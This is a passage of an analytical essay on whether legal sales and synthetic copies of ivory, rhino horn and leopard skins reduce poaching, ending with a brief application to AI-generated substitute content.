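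Their answer on the moratorium is less convincing. They objected that CITES had agreed to it in 2007, a year too early, and that nobody had offered a formal theory of why it would increase poaching. But Kremer and Morcom's model provides one, because in it dealers buy early when they expect scarcity, such as a long gap in the legal supply. The nine-year moratorium would also start only when the sale took place, and the final approval came in 2008. The sale and the moratorium were parts of the same deal, so the carcass data cannot separate their effects.

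Hsiang and Sekar also checked 16 economic measures that might explain the jump, such as Chinese incomes, trade with elephant countries, aid, investment and the number of Chinese workers abroad. In their 2016 reply, they wrote that none showed a break that could explain the poaching data. In the 2019 revision of their paper, ten of the 16 measures show a statistically significant break in 2008 in at least one model. They discount all ten because the break goes the wrong way, lasts only a year or comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. Most of these reasons look sound, but they depend on judging charts by eye, which the advisory group had complained about.

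### Why two ways of weighting the sites disagree

The most important technical dispute is over how to weight the sites, because the weighting determines whether there was a jump to explain. Hsiang and Sekar's main estimate gives every site equal weight, although one extra poached elephant can double PIKE at a site with only three carcasses and barely changes it at a site with 300. Fiona Underwood, a member of the advisory group, reanalysed the data and found that the jump disappeared when sites with more carcasses counted for more. The group adopted the same criticism, arguing that an unweighted linear model was wrong for such data and that better methods show a gradual rise from 2006 to a peak in 2011, with a brief dip in 2009. It advised CITES not to use the study in making policy.

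In *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, a World Bank blog post, Do, Levchenko and Ma split the 77 sites by size and found the jump only among the small ones, wherever they drew the line between 2 and 20 carcasses. Large sites showed a steady upward trend and nothing unusual in 2008. At 24 of the sites, rangers found fewer than three carcasses a year on average, while seven large sites accounted for 51.5 per cent of all the poached elephants in the data. Since most recorded poaching happens at large sites, they concluded that total poaching did not jump.

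Do, Levchenko and Ma then tested how fragile the result was. At sites with no more than two carcasses in 2008, they randomly relabelled some elephants from "illegally killed" to "not illegally killed", and did this 200 times for each number of changes. Relabelling seven carcasses was enough to make the jump statistically insignificant. Rangers had found nearly 1,000 carcasses that year, about 500 of them poached. The researchers suggested that rangers' judgements might really have shifted, because a large European grant paid for training around that time and rangers were recording fewer deaths as "unknown", which PIKE counts as not illegal.

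The seven-carcass result is easy to overstate, because losing statistical significance does not mean that the jump vanished. The exercise also relabeled every carcass in the same direction, at the sites where each one mattered most, whereas ordinary mistakes would go both ways. Better training could push the labels one way, but "unknown" deaths declined gradually, and a gradual change would not produce a sudden jump. Still, a finding that depends so heavily on a few carcasses at very small sites is a weak basis for a claim about global poaching.

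Hsiang and Sekar replied that the reanalysis contained coding and statistical errors, and that their result held at large sites after they corrected these. David McKenzie, an economist who helped run the World Bank blog, quoted their reply in *Weekly links September 30* and admitted that the blog's hosts should have checked that Hsiang and Sekar had a chance to respond before the critique was posted. Do, Levchenko and Ma then replied again and published their code and data, according to the blog post *The debate over poached elephants* (2016).

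In their reply to CITES and again in the 2019 revision, Hsiang and Sekar weighted the sites and found a jump of 0.128, almost identical to their original 0.129. Underwood had also used weights but found no jump. The difference is that she weighted each site by the number of carcasses found there that year, while Hsiang and Sekar used each site's average over all years.

Weighting years by their carcass counts can change the average PIKE considerably. Suppose poachers kill 10 elephants at one site in each of two years. In the first year 10 other elephants die, so PIKE is 0.50. In the second year a drought kills 90 others, so PIKE falls to 0.10 even though poaching hasn't changed. If both years count equally, the average is 0.30. If each year counts in proportion to its carcasses, the drought year counts five times as much and the average is only 0.17. In 2009, drought killed an extraordinary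 number of elephants at two Kenyan sites. Hsiang and Sekar attribute most of that year's dip in the combined index to those deaths, and they left both sites' 2009 observations out of their main analysis. Heavy poaching can instead push the weighted average up, because it adds carcasses and so gives the worst years more weight.

On this point Hsiang and Sekar have the better argument. Giving each site a fixed weight reduces the influence of tiny sites without letting a drought or a bad poaching year change the weights. Their estimate of 0.128 therefore answers the objection that small sites produced the whole jump. But it doesn't settle whether poaching at the large sites jumped or continued an existing trend, because that depends on a trend line fitted to only five years of data before the sale. Weighting substantially changes the slope of that line, as acknowledged in the 2019 revision.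 When the line is steeper, less of the later increase counts as a jump, which is why including 2002 cuts the estimate to 0.098.

The advisory group supported its criticism of linear models by citing *A statistically robust method for analyzing illegal elephant poaching* (2016), an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger faustusnotes. The analysis used a model designed for counts, which gives more influence to large numbers of carcasses, and still found that PIKE rose from 0.43 before the sale to 0.54 after it. A significant step remained after allowing for a trend over time. The analysis deserves little weight because it was simple and did not adjust for differences between sites, but it undermines the group's claim that any suitable method would make the step disappear.

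### What ivory prices add

Do, Levchenko and Ma also made a stronger argument than the one about seven carcasses. They plotted 4,873 prices of raw ivory and found no marked change in 2008 in either sub-Saharan Africa or China. Illegal sales in China could have risen even if the price there stayed steady, but the African price is more informative. If Chinese buyers had wanted more ivory or smuggling had become cheaper, traders would have had reason to offer more for tusks in Africa.

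At the supply elasticity of 0.4 that Do and colleagues estimated, a 66 per cent rise in poaching would require the price of ivory to more than triple (1.66 raised to the power of 1/0.4 is about 3.5). An increase that large should be visible even in rough data. A 10 per cent rise in poaching would require a price increase of only about 27 per cent, which could easily go undetected in figures collected from seizure records, websites and market surveys.

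The price data make a very large and sudden effect less likely, though they don't show that the sale was harmless. Hsiang and Sekar could respond that the sale made poaching less risky, so poachers killed more elephants at the same price. That seems unlikely, since an auction in southern Africa does not make rangers in other countries easier to avoid.

### Later research and China's ivory ban

The later peer-reviewed studies examined what drives poaching in general. In *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty, national corruption*, Hauenstein, Kshatriya and colleagues found that yearly poaching rates at 53 African sites closely followed indirect measures of ivory demand in the main Chinese markets. Differences between sites were associated with poverty and corruption. A larger study, described in the University of Oxford's *Human well-being is associated with reduced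 elephant poaching*, covered 10,286 illegally killed elephants at 64 sites in 30 African countries between 2002 and 2020, and used 3,012 ivory prices to estimate demand.

The link between poaching and Chinese demand is consistent with both sides of the dispute. If the sale made ivory more respectable in China, it would have increased poaching by raising demand. But demand could also have grown because incomes rose, and the correlation between demand and poaching cannot show which happened.

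China closed its domestic ivory market at the end of 2017, after tightening its rules in 2015 and signalling a complete ban in 2016. If a legal market encourages poaching, closing one should reduce it. *No Trade, No Killing* (Shi, Xu and Zhou, 2024) found that the ban coincided with a 50 per cent fall in poaching and a significant fall in seizures, with no rush of smuggling just before it took effect.

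Their finding fits Hsiang and Sekar's account, but it has the same weakness. Poaching had already peaked in 2011, well before China acted. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reports that PIKE dropped significantly after China and the United States announced their bans in 2015, and that the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore also tightened their rules. Because so many markets were closing in the same few years, it is difficult to tell how much of the fall was due to China's ban. The ban also did not end the trade, as illegal ivory is still available in China through online platforms and private networks, according to the University of York.

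The newest figures are encouraging. The number of poached elephants detected by rangers in 2021 was among the lowest on record, and ivory seizures have also fallen, except for a spike in 2019, according to Daily Maverick (2024). The number of carcasses detected depends on how much rangers search, so a low count is less reliable than a low PIKE. But PIKE had also fallen far below its peak by 2023, according to China Daily.

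CITES governments have become unwilling to repeat the 2008 ivory sale. At their December 2025 conference, Namibia's proposal to sell ivory needed a two-thirds majority but lost by 81 votes to 22. The same conference allowed Kazakhstan to trade horn from the saiga, a steppe antelope whose horn is used in traditional Chinese medicine. The governments were therefore deciding case by case, not rejecting all legal trade in wildlife products. For ivory, most would not take the risk, even though CITES's own advisers had rejected the best-known evidence that the 2008 sale did harm.

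### How much the episode can support

The 562 observations make the evidence look stronger than it is. The single announcement reached every site in the same year, so there is no unaffected group of elephants for comparison. Hsiang and Sekar's margins of error allow for poaching to rise and fall together at sites in the same country, but any other worldwide disturbance in 2008 would have looked like an effect of the sale. The test of the sale's effect is therefore a comparison of five years before it with six years from 2008 onward.

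On balance, the sale may have increased poaching, but probably by less than 66 per cent. The evidence points to some increase because the jump in poaching remains when the data are weighted sensibly, and because poaching fell when China closed its ivory market. A large increase is less likely because the African ivory price stayed flat, the timing within 2008 fits poorly, and CITES's own analysts found a gradual rise.

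The episode is stronger evidence against the hope that the sale would reduce poaching. The Economist suggested in 2008 that fresh legal ivory might lower the price and weaken the incentive to poach. None of the analysts in this dispute found a fall in poaching after the sale, including those who thought it had done no harm. Legal ivory could still have displaced some poached ivory without anyone detecting it. A 17 per cent fall in poaching would have lowered PIKE only from 0.34 to about 0.30, well within the margin of error, and other forces could have hidden an even larger fall. But it is hard to recommend a policy that might do serious damage when its benefit is too small to detect in the best available data.

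Hsiang and Sekar expect their result to hold for other slow-breeding animals that are expensive to farm, such as rhinos and tigers. They do not expect it to hold for crocodiles, which farmers can raise cheaply enough for legal skins to displace poached ones. Generated images and videos are more like crocodile skins because they are cheap to produce, so the ivory sale is poor evidence that they would fail to displace real ones. The sale is more useful as a warning about the other effects. The governments that approved it had assumed displacement would outweigh those effects, and eight years later their advisers still disagreed about whether it had.

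## Synthetic rhino horn and the case for and against selling it

Rhino horn consists mainly of keratin, the protein in human hair and fingernails, so several inventors concluded that they could manufacture it in unlimited quantities. Nobody has run a large open-market trial of synthetic horn, so the debate rests on economic theory, a few surveys and the behaviour of a market that was already full of cruder fakes.

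### The products and what became of them

Pembient, a Seattle company launched in 2015, engineered yeast cells to produce keratin, mixed in rhino DNA and trace elements, and used the result as ink in a 3D printer. According to Inside Science's *Synthetic Rhinoceros Horns Spark Economic Debate on Conservation* (2017), it planned to charge one-eighth the price of real horn. Its chief executive, Matthew Markus, told Mongabay in *Could synthetic rhino horns help save the rhino* (2016) that the idea came from wanting to duplicate objects the way a computer duplicates data. Pembient began with powder, which some people take as medicine, but switched to solid horn for carving after conservationists complained that powder would support false medical claims.

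Pembient never produced a life-size horn. In 2016 wildlife groups petitioned the US government to ban the sale and export of synthetic horn, which Markus said drove away investors. Washington state opened two investigations in 2018, which ended without charges. Pembient largely stopped work after COVID-19 arrived, and Michigan Public's *Could lab-grown rhino horns stop poaching?* (2024) reported that it would probably close that year. Ceratotech, which hoped to grow horns from rhino stem cells, was still looking for money. A third American company, Rhinoceros Horn LLC, had stopped operating in 2016. Its co-founder told Jones, in *Fake Rhino Horns Were Supposed to Foil Poachers. What Went Wrong?*, that its keratin powder had reached shops, but would not say how much it sold.

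*Creating artificial Rhino Horns from Horse Hair* (Mi, Shao and Vollrath, 2019) describes a cheaper method. Rhino horn is a tuft of tightly packed hair glued together by gland secretions. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and Fudan University, washed horse-tail hair in lithium bromide to remove its scaly outer layer, then bundled it and glued it with dissolved silk. A 10 cm piece took a few days to cure, and a 35 cm piece took weeks. The copy had about 9 hairs per square millimetre, compared with 7 in real horn, and started to decompose at about the same temperature. Its infrared spectrum was so similar that it would be hard to tell the two apart with a handheld spectrometer. The researchers did not compare DNA, so a genetic test might still identify the material as horse hair.

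Mi and colleagues left others to market the material and find out whether it would save any rhinos. Vollrath was bolder in The New York Times' *Scientists Created Fake Rhino Horn. But Should We Use It?* (2019), saying the team was giving "back street entrepreneurs the recipe". About two years later, Jones found that the horsehair horn had not caught on. CITES members voted in 2022 to regulate biotechnology copies in the same way as the species they imitate, which makes a legal international trial of lab-grown horn very unlikely.

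### Three ways to sell a copy

Markus expected Pembient to sell its horn under an honest label and dealers to pass some of it off as real. He also thought Pembient might leave horns in the wild for poachers to find. Broad and Burgess of TRAFFIC, an organisation that monitors the wildlife trade, pointed out in *Synthetic biology, product substitution and the battle against illegal wildlife trade* (2016) that these plans conflict. To sell copies openly, Pembient would have to convince buyers that they are as good as real horn, but passing copies off as real would lower prices only if buyers feared they were getting something much worse.

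Synthetic horn sold openly as a copy reduces poaching if enough current buyers accept it, it is much cheaper than real horn, and poachers respond to the resulting fall in the price of real horn. Pembient surveyed horn users in Vietnam and reported that 45 per cent would accept horn made in a laboratory, against 15 per cent for water buffalo horn, but people don't always buy what they say they would. The copy could also end up in a market of its own. Broad and Burgess give the example of farmed salmon, which at first competed closely with wild salmon but later had less and less effect on its price. If the same happened with synthetic horn, a company could sell tonnes of it without reducing poaching. And if buyers want horn because it is expensive, they have no reason to switch to a cheap copy.

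A covert copy enters the illegal supply chain as real horn, so it doesn't depend on buyers liking synthetic horn. Markus wanted his horn to "invade the illicit market and collapse it", he said in KUNC's *How one tech startup aims to disrupt the market* (2024). For poaching to fall, both traders and final buyers must be unable to spot the fakes, and buyers must know that fakes are circulating and value them much less than real horn. Sellers of real horn must also have no cheap way to prove that it is real.

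A visibly inferior substitute, such as buffalo horn sold as buffalo horn, doesn't make buyers doubt whether rhino horn is genuine, because they can see the difference. It helps only if people who would have bought poached horn buy it instead. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, campaigners promoted buffalo horn for dagger handles in Yemen and saiga horn for traditional medicine. Both rhino horn markets later shrank, but governments were banning the trade at the same time, and Broad and Burgess found no clear sign that the substitutes were pivotal.

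### Competition and hidden defects in Chen's model

The best-known case for selling synthetic horn comes from Frederick Chen, an economist at Wake Forest University. *The Economics of Synthetic Rhino Horns* (Chen, 2017) models a market in which some firms can make high-quality copies. In this model, how much poaching falls depends on how strongly those firms compete and how readily buyers accept the copies in place of wild horn.

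A made-up example, much simpler than Chen's model, shows why competition matters. Buyers want 120 horns at a price of zero and one fewer for each unit the price rises, so at a price of 70 they want 50. Poachers offer one horn for each unit of price above 20. A perfect copy costs 10 to make.

| Who makes copies | Price | Poached horns | Copies sold | Makers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 50 | 0 | – |
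| One firm, maximising profit | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1,800 |
| One firm, pricing poachers out | 20 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Many competing firms | 10 | 0 | 110 | 0 |

The single firm could end poaching by cutting its price to 20, but it would give up 800 in profit. It earns more by making fewer copies and sharing the market with poachers at a higher price. Even with a single firm, poaching falls from 50 horns to 20. In a post for HuffPost, Chen suggested subsidising production, encouraging more firms to enter, or helping a non-profit organisation acquire the technology.

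Making synthetic horn more attractive can raise the price poachers receive for wild horn. A co-founder of Pembient suggested that synthetic horn might be better than wild horn because it lacked contaminants. If buyers came to prefer synthetic horn but could not identify it, they would pay more for any horn, including poached horn, since it might be synthetic.

Chen's most unusual proposal is to do the opposite and give the copy a defect that buyers discover only after paying. Chen explained the reasoning in HuffPost's *Fake It 'Til the Rhinos Make It?*, using the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay the full price of a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling. Economists call this adverse selection. For horn, a simple version is:

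most a buyer will pay = r × V + (1 − r) × C

Here r is the share of horns on sale that are real, and V and C are what the buyer would pay for a known real horn and a known copy. Suppose V is 100, half the horns are real, and a defect reduces C to 20. The buyer will pay at most 60. A poacher whose costs are 70 gives up, which reduces the share of real horns and lowers the price further. If the copy is nearly perfect and C is 90, the buyer will pay up to 95, and would pay 90 even if every horn were fake. Buyers' doubt alone can't drive that poacher out, so near-perfect copies have to work by flooding the market until the price falls.

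Markus thought synthetic horn did not need a defect. He told Jones that a buyer who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a horn is fake might pay 50 per cent less, which is the formula with C set to zero. He thought buyers would lose interest in even a physically perfect copy once they learned it came from a laboratory. His company's survey is evidence against this, because people who would accept laboratory horn do not value it at zero.

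Chen's suggestions for defective horn include horn that is too brittle to carve, horn that deteriorates after purchase and horn that causes a stomach ache. The economist Doug MacMillan told Inside Science that deliberately inferior horn raises ethical problems, particularly if it makes people ill. During Prohibition, the US government contaminated industrial alcohol, reportedly causing more than 10,000 deaths, according to the same article. In Mongabay's *Fake it till you save it* (2021), Lucy Vigne, an expert on the ivory and horn trades, objected to any attempt to fool customers, and Chen agreed that this was a major ethical issue. Brittle horn is much easier to defend than horn that sickens people, since some households want horn to treat a child's fever.

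No company has an obvious reason to make such a product. Ordinary counterfeiters might not sustain the doubt either. Qian, Gong and Yuxin Chen predict in *Untangling Searchable and Experiential Quality Responses to Counterfeits* that sellers who pass fakes off as authentic can profit only while buyers trust the market. A government or charity would probably need to pay for a campaign meant to destroy that trust.

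### The conservation groups' objections

John Baker of WildAid, a group that campaigns to reduce demand for wildlife products, expects most consumers to miss the distinction between synthetic and real horn and conclude that using horn is acceptable. He also told Michigan Public that there is "no room for error" with rhinos, of which about 27,000 remained in 2022. The International Rhino Foundation and Save the Rhino International add in *Synthetic rhino horn* that copies could support medical myths, hamper the police and divert money from protecting rhinos. The two charities are especially worried that people who want horn but can't yet afford it might start with a cheap copy and move on to real horn as they grew richer.

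Chen accepts that an openly labelled copy risks increasing demand for real horn, but argues that critics wrongly apply this objection to every strategy. For example, selling copies that crumble would not obviously draw buyers into the trade. Chen also argues that some extra demand is not a sufficient reason to reject copies. In the permit model that Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes published later, the loss of stigma makes the price fall less. The reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured the effect of synthetic horn on either stigma or price.

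Solomon Hsiang, whose ivory research found that poaching jumped after the 2008 sale, told The New York Times that much of the theory behind fake horn goes against real-world evidence. His warning applies best to fake horn sold openly as synthetic. The 2008 sale put genuine ivory on a legal market and gave buyers no reason to distrust it, so it did not test the strategy of secretly selling fakes as real horn.

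WildAid's Peter Knights objected to that strategy more directly, saying that water buffalo horn already made up as much as 90 per cent of what dealers sold as rhino horn in Vietnam and that "this experiment is already running". The figure comes from TRAFFIC research, which estimated that up to 90 per cent of supposed rhino horn was fake. The two rhino charities cite that estimate correctly in one passage but give it as "more than 90%" in their summary. The estimate is little help in working out where the money goes, because the richest buyers may be getting most of the real horn.

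If every buyer chose blindly from a market that was 90 per cent fake, and fakes were worth nothing, the formula implies that a horn worth 100 would sell for 10. Real horn remained far too expensive for buyers to have been choosing this way. Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes put the average East Asian price at around $26,000 per kilogram in the years before their paper. The most likely explanation is that serious buyers can get proof that a horn is real. TRAFFIC found that fakes encourage the wealthiest customers to buy from people they trust, and buyers have told researchers that they ask for the rhino's tail or pay for DNA tests.

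The price had fallen from about $65,000 in 2011, which could mean that fakes were helping. Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes instead assume that supply had grown, because poachers killed more rhinos in 2016 than in 2011. The charities' argument that poaching kept rising despite the fakes is out of date. Poachers killed 1,349 rhinos in Africa in 2015 and 892 in 2018, according to The New York Times, and Sabin Center's *Chen* reports that poaching in South Africa fell by a further 16 per cent in 2025. Fakes may have contributed to the decline, but so may better protection and campaigns to reduce demand.

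Chen argues that even if buyers can verify horn, the cost of doing so makes real horn less attractive and reduces demand. In the example above, a buyer who spends 10 on a test will pay the seller at most 90, which still covers the poacher's costs of 70. Proof would have to cost more than 30 per cent of the horn's value to make poaching unprofitable here. A DNA test is unlikely to add that much to the price of a whole horn worth tens of thousands of dollars, and providing a tail as proof costs the poacher almost nothing. Chen is right that the cost of proof reduces demand, but the effect could be very small.

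Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes (2026) returned to the subject in their book *The Economics of the Wildlife Trade*, which examines how market concentration and unequal information affect conservation policies. According to Wake Forest University's *Rhino rescue* (2025), the book's broader reply to conservationists is that patrols, trackers and dehorning do not remove the desire to poach. On some reserves, poachers responded to dehorning by killing rhinos for the stubs. The book still proposes synthetic substitutes as one way to disrupt the market, but WildAid shares its emphasis on reducing demand. Baker's example is Taiwan, which was Asia's largest consumer of rhino horn in the 1980s. Demand there is now close to zero after foreign pressure, law enforcement and public education, which is good evidence that demand can collapse without large numbers of fakes on the market.

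Chen told Inside Science in 2017 that "the downside is worse if we don't try something different". That argument was stronger when poaching was near its peak. TRAFFIC's position remains the most reasonable. Broad and Burgess thought the covert strategy was more likely to fail, but that it would be rash to rule out synthetic horn altogether. A small trial of brittle carving material would be less risky than selling powder as medicine, though the 2022 CITES decision leaves little room for either.

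### Generated content and the price of proof

An AI developer that fulfils a request for substitute content is supplying an open copy, because the user knows the model made it. Chen's argument about mistrust doesn't support supplying such content, because privately receiving an image they asked for gives users no new reason to distrust real recordings. The developer has to rely on the ordinary case for an open copy, which requires users to accept it in place of the real thing.

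A lack of competition is less of a problem for AI-generated images than for synthetic horn, because free image models already exist and no single developer could keep prices high for long. But Chen's point about incentives still applies. A company that charges for subscriptions or usage earns more when interest in its product grows, so it would profit from the demand it claimed to reduce and have no commercial reason to make the content disappointing.

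Developers can also offer a visibly inferior copy by limiting realism, for example by allowing text or obvious drawings but refusing photographic images. Nobody would mistake such copies for evidence of a real crime. They would satisfy fewer people who want a realistic recording and would not change the value of real recordings.

Covert flooding starts when people pass generated files off as real. Suppose a website sells animal cruelty videos to viewers who insist on real cruelty. If viewers can no longer tell which videos are real, they will pay less, and a seller may stop hurting animals or switch to generated videos, much as Justice Kennedy predicted in *Ashcroft*. This could help where producers work for money. However, a convincing video has no equivalent of the stomach ache. A viewer who never discovers the deception has no reason to pay less, so flooding lowers prices only if viewers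 know about it and care.

Some of them would then look for proof, which could do more harm with recordings than with horn. A rhino's tail offered as proof comes from an animal the poacher has already killed, but a viewer who doubts existing videos might pay for a live one made to order, which requires new cruelty. Each horn also needs its own test, whereas once a trusted source has vouched for a video, anyone can copy it and recognise it again. The seller can't easily keep charging for a file that spreads freely, so new material becomes even more profitable by comparison.

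Provenance marks weaken a covert strategy, which depends on buyers confusing fakes with the real thing. Markus considered putting a hidden biological marker in his horn for customs officers to detect, but admitted to Jones that buyers could use it too. A machine-readable mark on generated video creates the same problem, because viewers can reject marked files as fake, and an unmarked file becomes somewhat more likely to be real. Developers that comply with the European Union's marking rule therefore have to produce copies that are openly fake, while tools that omit the mark will preserve some doubt about which files are real.

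Many fakes could lower the value of unverified material while creating a premium for verified material. The horn trade in Vietnam seems to have split roughly this way, with plentiful fakes for most buyers and trusted suppliers for the rich. If the same happened with recordings of real harm, average prices could collapse while a small group of committed buyers continued to pay for new abuse. How much the fakes reduced real harm would then depend on how many casual buyers had been financing it before the fakes arrived, which can't be inferred from a fall in the average price.

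## Which buyers accept a substitute, and when new buyers appear

Whether a buyer accepts a copy depends on why they want the original. Someone who grinds rhino horn to treat a fever wants it to work. A dancer who wears a leopard skin in a religious ceremony wants to honour a custom and look right to the congregation. A businessman who shares horn powder with clients wants them to know what it cost. An investor wants something few others can own.

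A copy can meet some of these wants much more easily than others. If people buy a product for what it does, a copy only has to work, or seem to. *Perception, Price and Preference* found that people who use Chinese medicine prefer wild ingredients because they think them more effective, but pay little attention to what the products they buy contain, which makes it possible to change the ingredients. Objects used in ceremonies are symbols, so a respected leader can declare a copy acceptable. Status is harder to copy, because it depends on what onlookers believe the object cost. Rarity is harder still, because a copy that is plentiful and recognisable as a copy is not rare.

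Buyers often mix these motives. In *Understanding utilitarian and hedonic values determining the demand for rhino horn*, Dang Vu and Nielsen found that users in Vietnam most often took horn for hangovers. That sounds purely practical, but the researchers could not fully separate it from the wish to project success in business.

### Leopard capes in the Shembe Church

The largest field study of a substitute comes from South Africa. Men in the Nazareth Baptist (Shembe) Church dance in leopard-skin capes at gatherings that can draw more than 50,000 people. Zulu custom reserved these skins for chiefs and royalty, but the church teaches that every man is king of his own household, and in recent decades ordinary followers have begun wearing them. Owning a skin without a permit is illegal, but nobody enforces the law at gatherings.

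In 2013 Panthera, a charity that protects wild cats, began giving followers a realistic imitation cape through a programme called Furs for Life. TimesLIVE's *Church helps leopards by changing its spots* (2016) reported that some people had predicted the programme would fail because real fur was a status symbol. For *Longitudinal assessment of illegal leopard skin use in ceremonial regalia*, Naude, Balme and colleagues collected 8,600 questionnaires from followers who were about to receive a cape, and later telephoned 2,300 of them. At the start, 21 per cent of recipients owned a real skin. The researchers reported that later acquisition of real skins fell by 7 percentage points and desire for them by 13 points, and that 95 per cent of followers were satisfied with the imitation.

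Among the 2,300 people in the follow-up, the share who wanted a real skin fell from 40 per cent at the start to 27 per cent. That comparison is like for like, but the fall in acquisition from 22 to 15 per cent is not. At the start, 22 per cent already owned a real skin, which they could have acquired at any time in their lives, whereas the 15 per cent acquired one between the two interviews. Over the same period, the share who owned a real skin rose from 22 to 33 per cent, so at least 269 people who had none when they received the imitation had one a few years later.

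This does not prove that the capes failed. Skins last for years, so ownership grows whenever people buy them faster than old ones wear out, and it might have grown more without the programme. The study had no randomly chosen group of followers who went without a cape, so nobody can say whether it would have. The researchers tried to make up for this with a statistical model, which predicted that 467 people in the follow-up would acquire a real skin, when only 343 did. But they fitted the model to ownership data, so it has the same weakness as the 7-point comparison.

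It is also unclear how much of the fall in desire came from the cape. Panthera taught every recipient about the law and the decline of leopards, and the share who believed that leopard numbers were falling rose from 17 to 48 per cent. A second model, based on followers' age and their knowledge of leopards and the law, predicted the fall in desire almost exactly, so the lessons alone might have achieved much of it.

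Improved employment was the best predictor of who went on to acquire a real skin. Followers whose employment had improved since they received the imitation had about 80 times the odds of those whose employment had not. The few who disliked the imitation had about 12 times the odds of the rest. These answers are self-reported, and people who had accepted a gift from a leopard charity had a reason to play down their interest in leopard skins. Still, a third of them admitted to owning one, so not all of them were hiding their interest.

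The programme had advantages that a commercial copy would lack. The capes were free, they went to men who already took part in the dances, and church leaders endorsed them. That endorsement probably mattered a great deal. When interviewers asked whose request would persuade followers to stop wearing real skins, 57 per cent said a church leader's would, 22 per cent said the Zulu king's and 10 per cent said that of Jacob Zuma, then South Africa's president.

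The imitations are widely used. Mabaso (2024), in *Under the skin of a culture*, surveyed 100 recipients and found that at least 90 per cent still had the cape after three years and wore it about six times a year. Panthera's *Furs for Life* estimates that nearly half of the garments worn in the dance are imitations. Neither figure measures how many real skins the dancers have given up, because both include any man who would otherwise have danced without leopard skin.

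### A king's decree in Zambia

Panthera repeated the programme among the Lozi people of western Zambia, where the evidence of displacement is stronger. Each year about 200 royal paddlers, chosen from roughly 1,000 candidates, ferry the Lozi king across the flood plain, traditionally wearing skirts of leopard and other spotted fur. In December 2019 the king decreed that only imitations could be worn at official ceremonies. Panthera had supplied 1,350 imitation furs by early 2022. The royal household keeps the furs and lends them to paddlers for the ceremonies.

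In *Evaluating synthetic substitutes to reduce illegal harvesting and support species recovery*, Malgaonkar, Whittington-Jones and colleagues (2026) examined the effects on both paddlers and leopards. Of the paddlers and would-be paddlers they surveyed, 66 per cent owned a real leopard fur in 2020, 19 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2024. In the main wildlife area that supplies the furs, average leopard density rose from 2.7 to 3.8 per 100 square kilometres between 2018 and 2024.

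Reported ownership of real furs fell faster by 2022 than wear alone would explain. Paddlers said a real fur lasted a little over four years on average, and the researchers calculated that ownership would have fallen by 43 per cent in two years if nobody had acquired another one, but it fell by 71 per cent. Some paddlers may have discarded or sold usable furs, or told interviewers they had none because of what the king had said. The samples were also small, with 86 people in 2020 and 57 in 2022. Over four years, ownership should have fallen by 99 per cent without new furs, but it fell by only 78 per cent, so some people were still acquiring them.

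About 21 per cent of those surveyed wanted a real fur, with no trend over the years. The decree and the free imitation furs seem to have changed what paddlers wore without changing what they liked, so demand could return under a later king who cared less. Fourteen per cent disliked the imitations, mostly because they wanted to preserve tradition, and two-thirds of that group wanted real fur. In 2020, about half of them said they had hunted leopards themselves, so the users who were hardest to persuade were also the most directly involved in the killing.

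The leopards' recovery is harder to credit to the furs. Police and rangers were cracking down at the same time, and wildlife court cases rose from 80 in 2018 to 213 in 2023. Malgaonkar and colleagues interviewed 22 local leaders, paddlers, wildlife officers and conservation staff, of whom 19 named action against traffickers as a cause of the recovery and 16 ranked the furs first or second. Leopard cases fell from 11.25 to 2.88 per 100 wildlife cases between 2018 and 2024, but that was a drop from only nine cases to four. Most of the researchers also work for Panthera. Still, leopards in two of the five monitored areas began to recover before rangers there adopted a new patrol system, and the furs may well have helped.

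### Horn buyers in Hanoi

Rhino horn buyers have no king or church to approve a substitute, so they rely on each other. The British Ecological Society's *Rhino horn consumers in Vietnam do not trust demand reduction campaigns* reports a study of 50 buyers and users, who distrusted campaigns and listened to people they knew who had used horn. Consumer research for TRAFFIC's *Rhino horn consumers, who are they?* found that the most popular benefit was emotional, with horn serving as a symbol of wealth and power.

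The best evidence on what these buyers would accept concerns farmed horn. In early 2020 Dang Vu, Nielsen and Jacobsen, in *Conserving rhinos by legal trade*, asked 220 people in Hanoi who had used horn and 125 who intended to use it to make 12 choices each. Each choice offered two horns, which differed in price, legality and whether the rhino was wild, semi-wild or farmed, plus the option of buying neither. From the pattern of choices the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each feature. Dividing that weight by the weight on price gives the extra amount a person would pay for the feature:

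extra payment = weight on the feature / weight on price

On average, people would pay 45.5 million dong (roughly $1,900) more per 100 grams for wild horn than for farmed horn, and 46.3 million dong more for legal horn than for illegal horn. These averages combine three very different groups. The table applies the same division to the weights Dang Vu and colleagues published for each group.

| Type of buyer | Share of sample | Extra for wild over farmed (million dong per 100 g) | Extra for legal over illegal (million dong per 100 g) |
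|---|---|---|---|
| Cares mainly about legality | 29% | 5 | 75 |
| Has weaker preferences | 31% | 10 | 20 |
| Cares mainly about wild origin | 40% | 115 | 23 |

At equal prices, a typical buyer in either of the top two rows would choose legal farmed horn over illegal wild horn. A typical buyer in the bottom row would choose wild horn unless it cost about 92 million dong more. The highest price in the experiment was 90 million, so these buyers might choose wild horn even if farmed horn were free. They also tended to have higher incomes. A University of Copenhagen summary (2022) concludes that a legal trade would probably shrink the black market without ending it, which fits these numbers. But if the 40 per cent who want wild horn also buy the most, the reduction could be small.

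Hypothetical choices are easier than real ones, and the researchers had shown everyone a video about humane dehorning, which may have made farmed horn more attractive. Farmed horn also comes from a real rhino. Laboratory horn was not among the options, so the most direct evidence on laboratory horn is still Pembient's own survey. A copy given as a gift also has to satisfy both the buyer and the recipient. Only 20 per cent of the users in the Hanoi experiment said they had bought horn themselves, and the rest had received it as a gift or at a party.

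The experiment gives some reason to expect less displacement than the ivory figures suggested. A 1 per cent rise in the price of a horn made people about 1.5 per cent less likely to choose it. If that were the elasticity of demand for the whole market, and rhino poachers responded to prices as weakly as ivory poachers do, 100 legal units would displace only about 21 illegal ones (0.4 divided by 1.91). The true number displaced is probably higher, because the 1.5 per cent includes people who just switched to the other horn on offer.

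### Bear bile and mammoth ivory

Wild bear bile still has a market despite the available substitutes, which suggests that some buyers want more than its chemical effect. Many people use bear bile as medicine, and manufacturers can synthesise one of its main active ingredients, ursodeoxycholic acid, which doctors prescribe for liver disease. Farms also supply bile from captive bears.

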